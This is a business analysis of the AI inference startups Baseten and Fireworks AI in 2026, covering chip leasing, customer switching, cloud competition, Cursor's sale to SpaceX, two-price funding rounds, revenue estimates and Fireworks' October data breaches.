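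Using many clouds helps Baseten most when it needs chips at short notice. Sacra's *Baseten Asset-Light Multi-Cloud Inference* points out that Baseten faces the same shortage as everyone else but has more places to look. The choice is also narrower than the number of clouds suggests. Srivastava thought about a dozen were good, with three or four in the top tier, and called some of the newer suppliers "kinda grifty". He still held a company meeting at 4 p.m. every day about matching capacity to demand.

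Because Baseten rents from many clouds, its leases probably end at different times, so a change in rents reaches it gradually. Renting this way doesn't let it return chips early, though. Baseten can also pass some of the risk to customers. According to Contrary Research, they can run its software on machines they already have and send only the overflow to Baseten's, in which case they bear most of the cost of idle chips.

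### How easily a customer can switch

A customer using an unmodified open-weight model can easily switch providers. Sacra's *Baseten's lower-cost token model APIs* notes that Baseten, Fireworks, Together AI and the chip company Groq all accept requests in the format that OpenAI made standard. A developer can therefore try the same work on each with few code changes. Sacra's *Inference Commoditization Threatens Fireworks Margins* cites a customer interview suggesting that switching could take only a few hours.

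The interview seems to be Asplund's *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia on serving state-of-the-art models with unified APIs*, with a former product manager at Hebbia, which sells an AI platform to businesses. Hebbia used Fireworks mainly to offer new open models as soon as they came out, and it valued guarantees about how many requests it could send at once. Sacra's *Clouds Commoditize Model Inference* adds that Fireworks beat both Amazon's service and Together AI on speed and simultaneous requests for some of Hebbia's work. Hebbia therefore had reasons to stay, even though it could have left in an afternoon. This is one customer's experience, and a rival could match each of these advantages.

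Free software makes it easier for competitors to match a provider's speed. In January 2026 the creators of vLLM and SGLang, the two main free serving programs, set up companies, which raised $150 million and $100 million respectively. Activant Capital estimates from its industry interviews that custom systems are about 10% faster than free ones for unmodified models and considerably faster for tuned ones. In the example above, a provider whose chips produced 10% fewer tokens would have a margin of 42% instead of 48%. That advantage is useful, but an aggressive price cut by a competitor would outweigh it.

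Activant also gives figures for how quickly such advantages shrink. FlashAttention, a free program for computing attention, comes from researchers now connected with Together AI. On Nvidia's H100, its third version reached 60% of the chip's theoretical speed, compared with 32% for Nvidia's own software. On the next generation of chips, the gap was smaller, with the fourth version reaching 72% and Nvidia's software 55%, and Nvidia soon caught up by adopting the same techniques. Because AI systems can write this kind of code, Activant expects the independent companies' technical advantage to last perhaps 18 to 24 months. Its interviewees already saw the specialists less as a source of lasting advantage than as a team that spends two weeks fixing performance after each new kind of model comes out.

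The startups reply that few of their customers use unmodified models. Fireworks says more than 95% of its tokens come from tuned models, and Srivastava said that almost all of Baseten's dedicated customers had also changed their models to get better answers or more speed. A tuned model takes more work to move, especially from Fireworks, which doesn't allow exports. Activant sees the demand for Baseten's portable models as evidence that customers fear being tied to one provider. But it expects Baseten to earn less in the long run, partly because customers can leave and Baseten relies on other people's low-level code.

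Srivastava's evidence that customers don't leave is strong on its face. He told No Priors that renting out bare GPUs was a commodity business, but that none of Baseten's top 30 customers had ever left after buying inference with the software included. He put annual net revenue retention at about 400%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending four times as much, even counting those who had left or cut back.

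However, if revenue from older customers grew fourfold while Baseten's total revenue grew twentyfold, older customers now account for only a fifth of the total. The other 80% comes from customers who have been with Baseten for less than a year and have hardly had time to leave. The figures also come from a period when customers who wanted to leave might not have found enough chips elsewhere.

A customer can also stay and still send much of its work to a competitor. Baseten named Cursor as a customer in its June announcement, and Sacra lists Cursor as a customer of both Together AI and Fireworks. If Cursor moved half its traffic from one of these companies to another, the first would still count it as a customer.

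### The big clouds as rivals and shops

The startups face harder competition from Amazon, Microsoft and Google than from each other. The three cloud companies own data centres, so they don't pay another cloud's profit on every chip. They also sell both closed and open models, so a customer can change models without changing supplier. A large company has usually already approved one of them for security and signed a spending agreement with it. Contrary Research's profile of Fireworks AI warns that such a company may choose its existing cloud even where Fireworks performs better, particularly in regulated industries.

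Sacra describes the discounts that cloud providers can offer. Amazon's inference service, Bedrock, takes 50% off jobs that can wait, and Microsoft sells usage in prepaid blocks. Fireworks offers the same 50% discount as Amazon. Bedrock also now accepts some open models that customers have tuned themselves. This matters more than the discounts, because it lets Amazon compete for the customised work that Baseten and Fireworks rely on to keep customers.

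Activant, using Amazon's figures, reports that spending by Bedrock's customers rose 170% in the first quarter of 2026. According to Sacra's profile of Baseten, the startup's annualised revenue tripled between December and March, a rise of 200%. The two businesses aren't equivalent, because Bedrock also sells closed models such as Claude, but Bedrock was evidently growing almost as fast as one of the fastest-growing startups in the market.

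Baseten and Fireworks sell through these companies as well as competing with them. Both have agreements with Amazon, and Fireworks' agreement includes funding for trial projects. Microsoft began offering Fireworks' service on its cloud in March. Bessemer Venture Partners compares that deal to Anthropic's partnership with Amazon, which gave Anthropic's models immediate reach among large companies. The comparison overstates Fireworks' position, because Microsoft's customers can run open-weight models without Fireworks, while Amazon's customers can get Claude only because Anthropic supplies it.

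The Microsoft service also started as a preview that did not meet Microsoft's commitments on keeping data in the European Union, the US government's cloud security standard or the rules for handling card payments. Activant argues that Microsoft would not have accepted these gaps for a minor gain in speed, so Fireworks' software must be very good. But companies often release previews before the paperwork is complete. In the meantime, the gaps excluded many of the cautious buyers who have the most reason to buy from Microsoft.

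In its profile of Fireworks AI, Sacra calls both partnerships partly defensive and sees a risk that Fireworks ends up as an add-on to its partners' platforms. Nvidia invests in both Baseten and Fireworks and makes most of their chips, but it also competes with them through a marketplace for GPU capacity, which it has run since buying a company called Lepton.

### Cursor's weight and its sale to SpaceX

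A company with its own chips can also buy the customer. On 16 June 2026, three weeks after Bloomberg reported Fireworks' talks, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX would pay $60 billion, entirely in shares. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and has its own very large data centres. *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported that the merger took effect on 14 August and made Anysphere a wholly owned subsidiary.

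How much Fireworks stood to lose is uncertain because neither company has published what Cursor pays. Sacra calculates that Fireworks' customers paid an average of about $28,000 a year in late 2025, but assumes that a few large ones supplied much of the revenue. The May claim about growth "apart from Cursor" is ambiguous, and only one reading of it bears on Cursor's share. If that reading is right and Cursor's spending stayed level, Cursor was paying at least $140 million a year, or 5,000 times the average. Its share of Fireworks' annualized revenue would then have fallen from 46% or more at the start of the year to at least 17.5% of the $800 million in May.

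On this reading, Fireworks was already becoming much less dependent on Cursor before the sale. In its July press release, Fireworks (2026) names four customers from different industries: Doximity, a network for doctors; the insurer Geico; the finance app Revolut; and the shopping platform Shopify. This shows that Fireworks sells to more than coding companies, but not how much any of these customers spends.

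Cursor has clear reasons to move its work. In a statement, it said it looked forward to using "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and to building models that cost less to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). It had already begun training a larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division. *SpaceX wrapping $60bn Cursor acquisition* (Forrester, 2026) reported that managers had told staff of plans to combine teams and perhaps drop the Cursor name.

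Fireworks' technical role in Composer gives it only limited protection against losing Cursor's business. Cursor hired it partly because the free software was slower and its own engineers were busy with training. But Activant reports that xAI already uses SGLang to serve Grok and for reinforcement learning, on more than 100,000 GPUs. SpaceX therefore has the chips, the software and people who know how to run them. Cursor may need Fireworks for longer for current models that depend on Kimi, because it got its commercial licence to Kimi through Fireworks. It would not need that licence for a model trained from scratch.

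Cursor may move its inference away from outside suppliers gradually. Neither its statement nor the reports of the merger give a date for the move. Nexithon Technologies still listed Cursor among Fireworks' customers in late October, and Baseten displays Cursor's logo too, but customer lists are slow to change and don't show how much work each customer sends. Nexithon also noted that Fireworks had released no revenue figure since July, before the merger closed, so any effect would not yet appear in its published numbers.

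Cursor's future spending may be a bigger loss to Fireworks than its current spending. Forrester quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that Cursor's annualised revenue will reach $33 billion in 2030. A supplier that kept even a small part of Cursor's inference could have grown with it.

Losing a large customer also reduces gross profit by a larger percentage than revenue if the chips stay on lease. Fireworks had $800 million of annualised revenue in May. At an assumed 50% margin, its direct costs and gross profit would each be $400 million. If it lost $140 million of Cursor's spending and its costs stayed the same, revenue would fall by 17.5% and gross profit by 35%, to $260 million, leaving a 39% margin. An investor who valued Fireworks at 19 times revenue would lower its valuation by about $2.6 billion, while one who used the equivalent multiple of gross profit would lower it by about $5.3 billion.

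In 2026, Fireworks could probably have sold Cursor's share of its chips to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, because rents were rising and other customers were short of capacity. The loss of a large customer would be far more serious after the shortage ended, when other buyers had plenty of choice and Fireworks was still paying for chips leased at peak rents.

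## June and July 2026: both rounds close

Despite the doubts about margins, investors valued both companies at more than the May reports had suggested. Baseten announced its round on 22 June and Fireworks followed on 16 July.

| | Reported in May | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten, new money | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Baseten, valuation | $11 billion | $11 billion for some investors, $13 billion for others |
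| Fireworks, new money | no figure | $1.505 billion |
| Fireworks, valuation | $15 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Fireworks, lead investors | Index Ventures and at least one other | Atreides Management, Index Ventures and TCV |

Fireworks' final valuation of $17.5 billion includes the new money, so investors valued the existing business at about $16 billion. Its valuation therefore rose by 7% if Bloomberg's earlier figure of $15 billion excluded the new money, or by 17% if it included it. Fireworks' annualised revenue grew by about 25% between the two announcements, so the ratio of its valuation to revenue fell slightly either way.

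Fireworks' investors also went ahead even though SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor a month earlier. Cursor had once supplied about half of Fireworks' revenue, according to The Next Web's *Fireworks raised $1.5bn on a bet that companies will build AI* (2026), though Lin Qiao said the customer base was now broader. The article doesn't say when Cursor's share was that high, but one reading of the May growth claim implies a similar share, 46%, at the start of 2026. Either the investors expected other customers to replace Cursor, or they had settled the price before the sale and chose not to renegotiate.

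Baseten's lead investors were Altimeter Capital, Conviction and Spark Capital, with Sands Capital and Wellington Management as co-leads. In *AI infrastructure startup Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn valuation*, Stanciuc (2026) names only Sands and Wellington as leads. She also reports that the Australian firm Blackbird made its largest investment ever in the round but declined to give the amount. Nvidia, which had previously backed both companies, joined Fireworks' round. Baseten did not name Nvidia among its June investors, but its list ended with unspecified "existing investors".

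### What the money is for

Both companies plan to spend the money on hiring and computing capacity. Baseten also plans to spend it on sales to large companies, and Fireworks AI on closer partnerships with Microsoft and Nvidia. Baseten said it would triple its workforce in 2026. Fireworks, which plans to hire engineers, had about 200 employees, and Qiao also wanted to triple that number by the end of the year, according to Quartz.

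Chips can easily cost more than new employees. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, 400 new employees would cost Fireworks $160 million a year. A three-year lease on about a thousand of Nvidia's B200 chips would cost $137 million at the rent Baseten's suppliers quoted in May, with 20% to 30% due upfront. If either company spent its whole $1.5 billion on these deposits, it could sign at least 36 such leases, but it would owe $5 billion to $7.5 billion in total rent, including the deposits. Neither company has announced such a plan, but using a large funding round this way would increase a provider's exposure to a fall in chip rents.

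Some of the money in a funding round may go to existing shareholders who sell their shares to the new investors, rather than to the company. Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI puts such sales at $20 million of the $250 million round in October 2025. Fireworks gave no breakdown for the July round.

### Two prices in one round

Baseten's blog post about the June round mentioned only the $13 billion valuation, but its press release gave both valuations. The Wall Street Journal had already reported the two prices on 18 June, according to Deutscher (2026), in *AI inference provider Baseten reportedly raising $1.5B in funding*. Neither account shows which investors paid which price, so it isn't clear whether the lead investors paid the lower one.

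*The Art of the Two-Step*, by Louis Lehot, a partner at the law firm Foley & Lardner, says that in a two-step deal a lead investor normally commits money at one valuation, and other investors buy in three to eight weeks later at a much higher one. In Lehot's example, the valuation rises from $200 million to $500 million. He cites a count by Carta of 20 such deals in six to twelve months, with more of them towards the end of 2025.

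The two groups may not hold identical shares. *The Illusion of the $1B Unicorn* (Lynch, 2026) describes companies selling several series of preferred stock at different prices within one round. If a company is sold, preferred shareholders are normally paid before ordinary shareholders. An investor who pays more per share may therefore get a larger claim on the proceeds, which makes the higher price a little less generous than it looks.

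A lead investor can argue that it deserves a discount for negotiating the terms and committing a large sum before anyone else. It also gets a quick gain on paper. An investor who bought Baseten shares at the $11 billion valuation could mark them up by 18% once others had bought at $13 billion, though it might not find a buyer at that price. The company can announce the higher valuation, which Lehot says helps with hiring and reassures customers. The help with hiring presumably mattered to Baseten, which was trying to triple its staff at the same time as Fireworks.

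Sometimes the business has become more valuable between the two sales. If Baseten's revenue grew by 18% after March, $13 billion would be the same multiple of revenue that $11 billion had been in March. That growth is quite plausible, since revenue had tripled in the previous quarter. The investors who paid less may have agreed their price in the spring.

To find the average price, one has to count how many shares each group's money bought:

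**average valuation = total money ÷ (money at lower price ÷ lower valuation + money at higher price ÷ higher valuation)**

Suppose Baseten raised half of its $1.5 billion at each price and had 1 billion shares after the round. Half of the money then bought 68.2 million shares at $11 each, and the other half bought 57.7 million at $13. Investors therefore paid an average of $11.92 a share, which values the company at about $11.9 billion. This is below $12 billion because the same amount of money buys more shares at the lower price.

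Nobody has published how much was invested at each price. If investors put in $1 billion, the amount under discussion in May, at the lower price and another $500 million at the higher one, the average valuation was $11.6 billion. If they invested only $100 million at the higher price, the average was $11.1 billion, and Baseten could still have announced a $13 billion valuation.

Critics object mainly to this pricing structure. Dina (2026), in *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*, calls it a tactic that AI startups use to raise their headline valuation. Lehot reports that some institutional investors refuse to join such rounds, and that accountants see problems when funds record immediate gains on shares they can't readily sell. He also warns founders that investors in the next round will find the lower price and ask what changed.

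Baseten's higher price was only 18% above the lower one, compared with 86% in Modal's May round and 150% in Lehot's example. The $13 billion headline valuation therefore can't overstate the average price by more than 18%, however the money was split between the two prices. Using the wrong month's revenue can cause a larger error.

### Fivefold growth, but since when?

Fireworks' claim of fivefold revenue growth is ambiguous, but it probably refers to the previous twelve months, the period given in Reuters' *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks valued at $17.5 billion in latest funding* (2026). Since the October round, revenue had grown fourfold based on Renbarger and Weber's starting figure of $250 million, or about 3.6-fold based on SiliconANGLE's figure of $280 million.

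If anything, the confusion makes Fireworks' growth look slower. Fivefold growth in twelve months is about 14% a month, while fourfold growth in nine months is about 17%. Even starting from $280 million, growth since October is about 15% a month.

Fireworks' claim that its daily tokens rose from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion over the same period is harder to reconcile with other reported figures. telecomlive.in's *As AI industry booms, Lin Qiao, CEO of $4 billion startup*, which relays a Business Insider interview, gives 10 trillion in late 2025, 13 trillion in early 2026 and 15 trillion by the time of the interview. The 15 trillion figure therefore seems to date from the first half of 2026, not from the October round or the summer before it.

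Measured from October's 10 trillion tokens, Fireworks' volume had quadrupled by July, growing about as fast as its revenue. The company earned roughly 6.8 cents per million tokens in July, compared with 6.8 to 7.7 cents in October. Its revenue seems to have grown almost entirely because it served more tokens. Revenue per token probably never doubled, as it would have if the 15 trillion figure dated from mid-2025.

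Growth had also slowed, from about 21% a month earlier in the year to about 14%. Revenue had passed $800 million by 27 May and $1 billion by 16 July. The 14% rate is rough because Fireworks gave only the thresholds it had passed. 20VC's *Lin Qiao* (2026), a podcast interview published four days after the announcement, included a forecast of $2 billion in annualised revenue before the end of the year, which would require Fireworks to keep growing by about 13% a month. 20VC is also a venture fund and had just invested in the round.

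More than 95% of Fireworks' tokens came from customised models, but nearly all of those tokens could have come from a few heavy users with their own models, such as Cursor. Fireworks claimed over 10,000 customers in October 2025, and thousands of the smaller ones may have used standard models. Baseten's press release describes more modest use of custom models in the market, with leading app companies spending 30% to 50% of their model budgets on custom and post-trained models. The rest presumably goes mostly to closed models.

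### Baseten's billion calls

Baseten didn't disclose its revenue in dollars in June. It said that revenue had grown 20-fold in a year and inference volume 40-fold, so its revenue per unit of volume had halved. It didn't say how it measured volume. Customers may have been paying lower prices, but they may also have moved to smaller models or sent shorter requests, which cost less to serve.

Whether the halving hurt the business depends on costs. If Baseten used to charge $1 for work that cost it 50 cents and now charges 50 cents, its cost must fall to 25 cents to keep its 50% margin. Better software and fuller batches could achieve that in a year, but the 94% rise in rent that its suppliers proposed in May would push the cost up.

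Baseten also said it handled more than a billion calls a day. If its annualised revenue was still about $600 million, as in March, it earned at most 0.16 cents per call. The 60,000-token example request in Fireworks' documentation costs 20 times as much at list prices, so many of Baseten's calls are probably small. Deutscher notes that one of Baseten's three main inference engines is for simpler models that classify data or prepare it for searching, and a call to one of these may involve a single sentence.

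### More tokens than Google or OpenAI

CNBC's numbers count tokens, but The Next Web wrote, based on them, that Fireworks handles more requests each day than Google or OpenAI report serving developers. Token counts alone don't show how many requests a company handles. Forty trillion tokens could be 667 million requests of 60,000 tokens each, or 40 billion requests of 1,000.

The comparison also counts only traffic from "developers", meaning other companies that call the models from their own programs. It excludes what people type into ChatGPT or the Gemini app, and the text that Google's models process for its search engine. Fireworks has no comparable consumer products, so the comparison sets nearly all of its traffic against only part of Google's and OpenAI's.

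Fireworks went from 15 trillion tokens a day to more than 40 trillion within months, so if Google's or OpenAI's figure was even one quarter older than Fireworks', the comparison could also considerably overstate Fireworks' relative volume.

Tokens also differ in how much computation they require. If all of Fireworks' traffic looked like its example request, about 33 trillion of the 40 trillion daily tokens would be cached input, and the models would generate only 1.3 trillion. Model size also matters. Generating a token with Kimi K2.5 takes roughly six times as much arithmetic as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

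Fireworks' revenue averages about seven cents per million tokens, which also helps explain how it can rival the big labs in token volume while having, according to The Next Web, only a fraction of their revenue.

The comparison is still some evidence of demand for open-weight models. Even if most of the tokens are cheap, a company with 200 employees is processing enough of them to be compared with two of the largest AI developers.

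### A fifth to a tenth of the cost

Qiao told CNBC that Fireworks was "five to 10 times cheaper" than a closed model of equivalent quality. List prices are roughly in line with this. A million output tokens from GLM 5.3 cost $4.40 on Fireworks' current price list, while the same number from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 cost $25 to $30 in the spring, or 5.7 to 6.8 times as much.

The problem is the phrase "equivalent quality". Activant Capital wrote in August that GLM 5.2, then the leading open-weight model, scored about as well on one broad index as GPT 5.2 had six months earlier. GLM 5.2's price should therefore be compared with that of GPT 5.2, which may well be lower than that of OpenAI's newest model. A customer who needs the quality of the best closed model can't get it from a standard open one.

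Tuning can close the gap for a particular job. Cursor's Composer 2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on coding tests at a tenth of the price. This is good evidence for the upper end of Qiao's range, though Cursor may have accepted a thin margin.

Others who stand to gain from the argument have claimed smaller savings. Blackbird estimates that specialised open models cost 60% to 80% less, which makes them 2.5 to 5 times cheaper, while Qiao's range starts at 5 times.

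Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. A better measure is the cost of each completed task:

**cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate**

In an invented example, a closed model costs $25 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so each completed task costs about 56 cents. An open model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 40,000 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, so each completed task costs about 27 cents. A fivefold saving per token can therefore shrink to about a twofold saving per completed task. The saving per task can also exceed the saving per token if tuning makes the open model's answers shorter and more reliable.

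Large companies seem to have run into this problem. In September, Estrada's *McKinsey* (2026), a Fortune article, reported that experts at the consultancy thought savings per token were not reaching companies' bottom lines. They advised managers to track something other than the cost per token. Cheaper tokens also encourage people to use more of them, so a company's bill can rise even when each task has become cheaper.

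Customers who rent dedicated chips pay for idle time too. A chip that would be ten times cheaper than a closed model when fully used is only about three times cheaper when it is busy a third of the time. Tuning also costs money before the savings begin. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a month on a closed model and could cut that to $20,000 with a tuned open one. If the tuning and testing cost $500,000, the company recovers the money in just over six months, and a better base model will probably have come out by then. A company with ten times the traffic recovers it in less than three weeks.

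## August to early December 2026: a breach, new talks and Baseten at $30 billion

In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks' systems twice. The same month, Business Insider reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion. Fireworks had not announced a deal by early December. On 3 December, Baseten announced a deal to raise $3 billion at valuations of $26 billion and $30 billion, both above Fireworks' July valuation of $17.5 billion.

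### Two intrusions in three weeks

On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company said the intruder reached keys that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model answers. These keys are long passwords that let one program use another company's service. In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had taken account or model data.

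A second, worse intrusion began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they reached the machines through that company and ran their own program on them, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks detected this the same day and said it had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Customers heard about the second hack on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

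The intruders obtained billing addresses, invoices, account balances and the names and descriptions of customers' projects. From a few customers they also got keys, parts of datasets and the parameters of unfinished models. Fireworks doesn't store card numbers, so those weren't exposed. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had seen customers' prompts or the answers they got back, because its inference service doesn't keep them by default.

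Fireworks reported the attack to the police and hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary access rights and disconnected infected machines from the rest of its network. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading their datasets for training and batch jobs, and moved some training to a separate, better protected environment.

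The assurance about prompts may have seemed broader than it was to users of Notion, a workspace app and Fireworks customer. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) confirms that the exposed data included transcripts of users' chats with its AI. Notion had been using Fireworks to classify chats for a feature called Insights. The transcripts were apparently stored as a dataset for that work, so a promise not to keep inference traffic didn't protect them.

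*Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the leak affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where, but that offers little protection to someone who pasted a password into a chat. Notion advised affected customers to replace any such credentials. On 17 November, *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Notion had since found exposed keys to other companies' services.

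### Why a provider is worth breaking into

A thief can easily make money from a stolen key to an AI model by selling access at a discount. Buyers run their own work through it, and the key's owner gets the bill. Security researchers call this "LLMjacking". Greig reports that Google and its incident response firm Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. At Fireworks' list price of $13 an hour per chip, $100,000 would rent about 320 of Nvidia's B200 chips for a day.

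A thief who breaks into a supplier of app companies may get many companies' keys at once instead of just one company's, and Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers. Braintrust, which also holds customers' keys to AI models, had a similar breach in May. SecurityWeek reported that at least one Braintrust customer was affected and three others noticed suspicious jumps in their AI use.

Customers also give providers keys to their own systems so that the providers can fetch data to work on. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what happened to two other Fireworks customers. One of them, Uber, had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts.

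Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of "traces", records of what its coding agents had done. Some traces still contained working credentials, which led to a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, appearing on Cursor's extension marketplace. The attack on Fireworks, an inference supplier, had therefore put at risk programmers who may never have heard of the company.

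Fireworks evidently still had a working key to Cursor's data when the intruders got in, so the two companies had not completely separated after SpaceX bought Cursor in August. The key is not evidence of how much Cursor was still spending with Fireworks.

Post-training gives a provider more to protect. A plain inference service can delete a request as soon as it has answered, but tuning often involves storing examples and produces a model worth stealing. A LoRA adapter is small enough to copy quickly, and anyone who has one can run it on the same free base model. Fireworks offers a training toolkit that it says keeps no customer data by default, which avoids part of the problem. But some customers had left datasets and half-trained models on Fireworks' systems, and the intruders reached them.

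### How quickly Notion left

On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. By the next morning Notion had disconnected its systems from Fireworks, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had stored there. Fireworks did not warn that real customer data might be involved until 6 November, 13 days after the second intrusion.

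Notion had been using Fireworks for Insights and to run open-weight models in its product. It switched off Insights, stopped using Fireworks for the models, and reported no damage to other features. Notion took one night, which is better evidence of how easily a customer can leave than analysts' estimates earlier in the year that switching would take a few hours for unmodified models.

A customer with a heavily tuned model would probably have found this harder. Notion was also reacting to an emergency, and may have accepted costs that it wouldn't have taken on to save 10% on its bill. Fireworks hasn't disclosed how many other customers left.

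### Fireworks at $30 billion to $40 billion

Fireworks last published a revenue figure in July, when it announced $1 billion a year. The valuation under discussion in October would be 30 to 40 times that figure, about twice July's multiple of 17.5. Investors presumably had newer numbers. In July, Lin Qiao had forecast annualised revenue of $2 billion before the end of the year, which required growth of about 13% a month. If Fireworks kept to that pace, its annualised revenue was about $1.5 billion in late October, and the valuation would be 20 to 27 times revenue.

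At July's revenue multiple, a $30 billion valuation would require revenue of about $1.7 billion, and a $40 billion valuation about $2.3 billion. If Qiao's forecast came true, revenue would be high enough to support the $30 billion valuation by the end of the year. The $40 billion valuation would require either revenue above the forecast or a higher multiple.

Fireworks had grown by about half since July, to 304 employees, according to a Contrary Research profile updated on 20 October (Bordeaux, 2026). Qiao's plan to triple the staff by the end of the year would mean roughly 600. The profile still listed July's Series D as the latest round.

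Early-stage talks can fail. Fireworks' customers also didn't learn of the second hack until November, so a price discussed in October may not include a discount for it. An investor would now want to know how many customers followed Notion, and whether large companies with strict security rules had delayed signing. Outsiders can't tell, because Fireworks reports only an occasional revenue total.

### Baseten's Series G

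Details of Baseten's new round had also leaked. On 31 October, EconoTimes' *Baseten Seeks $2 Billion in Funding at Valuations Up to $30 Billion* (2026) reported that the company planned to sell shares in two stages, first at a $26 billion valuation and later at $30 billion, with the existing investor Sands Capital leading. Dina (2026), in *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*, reported the same terms the next day, citing Bloomberg.

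Both prices proved right. The company raised $3 billion instead of $2 billion, and Altimeter Capital joined Sands as a lead investor, as Webrazzi confirms. *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* (Faisal, 2026) also lists Nvidia, Greylock, General Atlantic, CapitalG, Spark Capital, Wellington Management and Sound Ventures among the investors. Nvidia, which Baseten hadn't named in June, had now publicly invested in both companies within five months.

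As in June, Baseten hasn't disclosed how much it raised at each price. If it raised half the money at each, the average valuation was about $27.9 billion. The higher price was 15% above the lower one, compared with 18% in June.

Both lead investors already owned shares from the June round, in which Altimeter was a lead and Sands a co-lead. Existing investors know a company's accounts better than a newcomer would, so their willingness to pay more than twice June's price is some evidence of what Baseten was worth. But a higher price also lets them report a profit on the shares they bought earlier. The same price from a new lead investor would have been stronger evidence.

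Baseten's valuation rose from $13 billion to $30 billion, or 2.3 times as much, but that also overstates how much those earlier shares gained. If the new figure includes the $3 billion that investors had just put in, as it normally would, each existing share was worth at most about 2.1 times its June price. Any shares issued since June to employees, or to the owners of companies that Baseten bought, would reduce the gain further.

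### Three times what?

Baseten said its annual recurring revenue had tripled since the June round. As in June, it gave a growth rate without a dollar figure, so its valuation multiple depends on the revenue one assumes for June. Sacra's latest estimate, from March, is $600 million a year. If revenue was still $600 million in June, it had reached $1.8 billion by December.

It was probably higher than that by June, since it had tripled in the first quarter. Even 10% growth a month would have taken it to about $800 million. A third estimate starts from the June press release, in which Baseten said it had grown about 20 times over the previous year. If revenue rose steadily from $30 million in March 2025 to $200 million that December, it was about $56 million in June 2025, and 20 times that is $1.13 billion.

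| Annualised revenue in June 2026 | Three times that | Multiple at $26 billion | Multiple at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million, as in March | $1.8 billion | 14 | 17 |
| $800 million, after growth of 10% a month | $2.4 billion | 11 | 13 |
| $1.13 billion, 20 times the estimate for June 2025 | $3.4 billion | 8 | 9 |

The last row is the least reliable. The unnamed source in May had also described the growth to March as twentyfold, and Baseten may have repeated that comparison in June. A multiple between 11 and 17 seems most likely.

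In every row, investors paid less for each dollar of revenue than they had in June, because revenue tripled while the valuation rose only 2.3 times. Part of the reason may be that they had agreed on the prices by the end of October. Revenue grew by about 23% a month between the two announcements, so on the lowest estimate it was about $1.5 billion a year when the terms leaked. That makes the multiple about 18 at the lower price and 20 or 21 at the higher one, close to the 18 times revenue in the May talks. Investors may have used much the same multiple as in May, with revenue continuing to grow after they agreed on the prices.

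### Net dollar retention above 400%

Baseten also reported net dollar retention above 400%, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. In May, Tuhin Srivastava had put the same measure, also called net revenue retention, at about 400%.

At 100%, increased spending by some customers exactly offsets cuts and departures by others. Software companies are usually pleased with 120%, so 400% is unusually high. It means customers from late 2025 were together spending more than four times as much a year later.

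High net dollar retention doesn't mean that every customer stayed. Suppose a provider has ten customers who each spend $1 million a year. A year later, four have left, five spend the same as before and one spends $36 million. The group's spending has risen from $10 million to $41 million, so net dollar retention is 410%, even though 40% of the customers left. Srivastava also said in May that none of Baseten's 30 largest customers had ever left, so its real situation is probably much better than this example. But the percentage alone doesn't rule out heavy dependence on a few fast-growing customers.

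Together with the revenue estimates, the figure also indicates how much of Baseten's revenue comes from customers it already had at the end of 2025. Its annualised revenue was then about $200 million. If those customers now spend at least four times as much, they bring in at least $800 million. That is 44% of the total if revenue is $1.8 billion, or 24% if it is $3.4 billion. In the spring the same calculation gave only a fifth, because older customers' spending had grown fourfold while total revenue had grown twentyfold.

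That suggests the revenue may last, because more of it now comes from companies that have used Baseten for at least a year. TrustList names Canva, Coinbase, Datadog and HubSpot as customers, which suggests a wider range of buyers than coding tools and medical apps. Much of their spending may still depend on use. A customer that quadrupled its use in a year can cut it much faster, unless it has reserved capacity.

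### From running models to the work around them

Baseten added four products this year. Grid routes requests between models, Sandboxes gives AI agents a place to run code, Loops handles training, and joey-1 is Baseten's own model.

Routing saves money because many requests don't need the best model. If a closed model costs $25 per million tokens and an open one $5, sending 70 of every 100 equal-length requests to the open model cuts the average cost from $25 to $11. The router will sometimes choose the wrong model, though. If 14 of those 70 requests get bad answers and have to be rerun on the closed model, the average rises to $14.50 and the saving falls from 56% to 42%. Much of the value therefore depends on how well the router can identify difficult requests before sending them to a model.

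A router can also protect Baseten when customers' preferences among models change. A customer that sends its requests through Grid can adopt a new model without changing providers, if Baseten offers it. But a customer used to switching models easily may also expect to switch providers easily.

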